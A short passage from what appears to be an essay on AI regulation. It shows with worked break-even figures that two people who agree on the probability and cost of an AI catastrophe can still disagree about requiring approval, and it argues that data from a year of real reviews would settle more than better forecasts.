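Two people could therefore agree that p is 3% and D is $1 trillion and still reach opposite conclusions. If one thinks approval would prevent half of all catastrophes and reduce AI's benefits by 1%, it breaks even when p is 1.1%, so she supports it. If the other thinks it would prevent a quarter and reduce the benefits by 5%, it breaks even when p is 10.2%, so he opposes it. A better forecast of catastrophe would probably not settle their argument. They would learn more from a year of real reviews, with published figures for how long each one took and what it found.
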